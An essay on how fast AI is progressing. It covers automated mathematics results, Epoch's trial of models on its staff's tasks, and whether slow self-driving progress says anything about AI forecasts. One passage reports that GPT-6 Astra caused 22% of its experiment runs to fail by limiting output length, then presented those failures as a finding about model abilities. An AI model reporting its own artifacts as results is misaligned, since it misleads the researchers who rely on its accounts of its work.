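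The October results show how much checks and retries can do. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them solve the problem fully and another 27% solve special cases. 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI withdrew three results and repaired 14. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced no result for nine in ten of them. A self-driving taxi that failed that often would never be allowed on the road. In mathematics the failures only used some computing time, and the successes made for perhaps the biggest day in the subject's history.

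These models could make discoveries before they were in public use. That counts against any general claim that AI has to learn by doing real jobs, though earlier models had hundreds of millions of users, and what companies learned from them may have helped. The five signatories of the Asterisk statement expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, these results proved them wrong within a year, and even the signatories who forecast short timelines were too cautious.

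Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a laboratory breakthrough doesn't refute them, because their thesis is that AI's effects on the world will arrive slowly. The mathematical results fit that thesis so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He thinks it would be foolish to hold this against the results, because mathematics usually becomes useful only after people have understood the new ideas and built on them. But Narayanan and Kapoor's reply also stops capability results from counting in favour of the normal-technology view, which then has to rest on evidence about how AI is used.

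### Work without an answer key

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. The tasks included planning a research project and designing a chart, and the researchers graded the results as they would an employee's. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a person would have to find and fix the other 35%.

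One mistake by GPT-6 Astra is especially relevant to the idea that AI will soon automate AI research. In an experiment on other models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. That conclusion would have been wrong even if every line of its code had passed a test.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six models in November, including newer ones, and none met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. The remaining points may be harder to gain, since Hong and colleagues suspect that models pick up the easy criteria first. By October, though, Fable 5.1 could usually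 make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan described the same pattern as a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable answers and open-ended ones. A reliable check gives reinforcement learning a score to improve against during training, and it filters out bad attempts before anyone relies on them when the model is in use.

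Poor results on open-ended work are a problem for short-timeline forecasts, because AI research includes plenty of such work. According to a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, *AI 2027*'s self-assessment found that events had moved about 65% as fast as predicted, but that AI had sped up AI research by only 17% of the predicted amount. The second figure matters more because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

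However, the same results don't show that open-ended work needs deployment. Fable 5.1 drew one chart so crowded with information that it communicated very little, and Epoch's staff could see this without publishing the chart or giving it to a client. A task can require human judgement but not deployment. A company could hire experienced people to grade thousands of such charts in private, which costs money but needs no permit and puts nobody at risk. The driving argument applies to open-ended work only where experienced people can't recognise a mistake until it has had consequences, such as when an annoyed customer leaves a year later.

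### Do missed driving forecasts discredit AI forecasts?

Recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Company leaders made the opposite mistake when they promised driverless cars within a few years, an example that people who doubt short timelines often bring up. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so by less. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

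Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Company leaders made the forecasts about cars that failed so badly, and those in AI have the same financial reasons for optimism. So it still makes sense to discount what chief executives promise, though the discount for the past 18 months would have been small. Applying the same discount to everyone else's forecasts would have made them less accurate.

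Forecasts also differ in what they predict. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a forecast in 2021 whose technical predictions were "eerily accurate", while its predictions about society were mostly inaccurate. Musk's forecasts about cars involved both technology and society, since a robotaxi service needs capable software, a company willing to take the risk and somewhere to operate. A FrontierMath score depends only on the software. Forecasts can be too slow about use as well as capability. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Customers were paying for AI sooner than expected, although revenue doesn't measure how much their work had changed.

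*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. At the time, the three *AI 2027* forecasters who signed the joint statement had median forecasts of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for strong AGI. By that November they had moved them back to 2030, 2035 and 2033, much as the carmakers had moved their own dates. A forecast that moves back by two to four years in seven months deserves some suspicion. But the mathematical results of 2026 came sooner than the same people expected, so a habit of predicting everything too early can't explain their record.

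### Arguing from one case

Driving differs from proving theorems in every column of the feature table, and it also requires physical cars. If self-driving took twenty years to develop and automated theorem proving didn't, we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences was responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor's original contrast with AlphaZero has the same weakness, because chess also differs from driving in nearly every respect that might matter.

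Self-driving cars are also an unrepresentative case, because people discuss them for having taken so long. Translation software is rarely cited as an example of slow progress, although early translation programs also worked well in demonstrations and badly in use. A short-timeline forecaster who generalises from mathematics makes the opposite mistake, since errors in mathematics seem to do less harm and be easier to catch than errors in almost any other serious work.

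Driving is also weaker evidence for the lesson people draw from it than they assume, because most of the delay came from waiting for better methods. Language models already have many of those methods, so the twenty years that cars took is a poor reason to expect AI agents to take as long.

Applying lessons from self-driving cars to other AI can give mixed results. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article by a former adviser to America's road-safety agency, argued that the AI in cars and the AI in chatbots rest on the same principles. Cars struggled when the world didn't match their training data, so language models would too. This prediction has held up poorly in mathematics, where language models have solved open problems whose solutions weren't in their training data.

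The adviser also warned that AI needs constant maintenance because the world changes. The adviser's example was a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023, after its software had estimated the bus's length from that of an ordinary bus. The warning should also apply to an agent that handles refunds, because companies change their refund policies, but it doesn't apply to a theorem, which stays proved.
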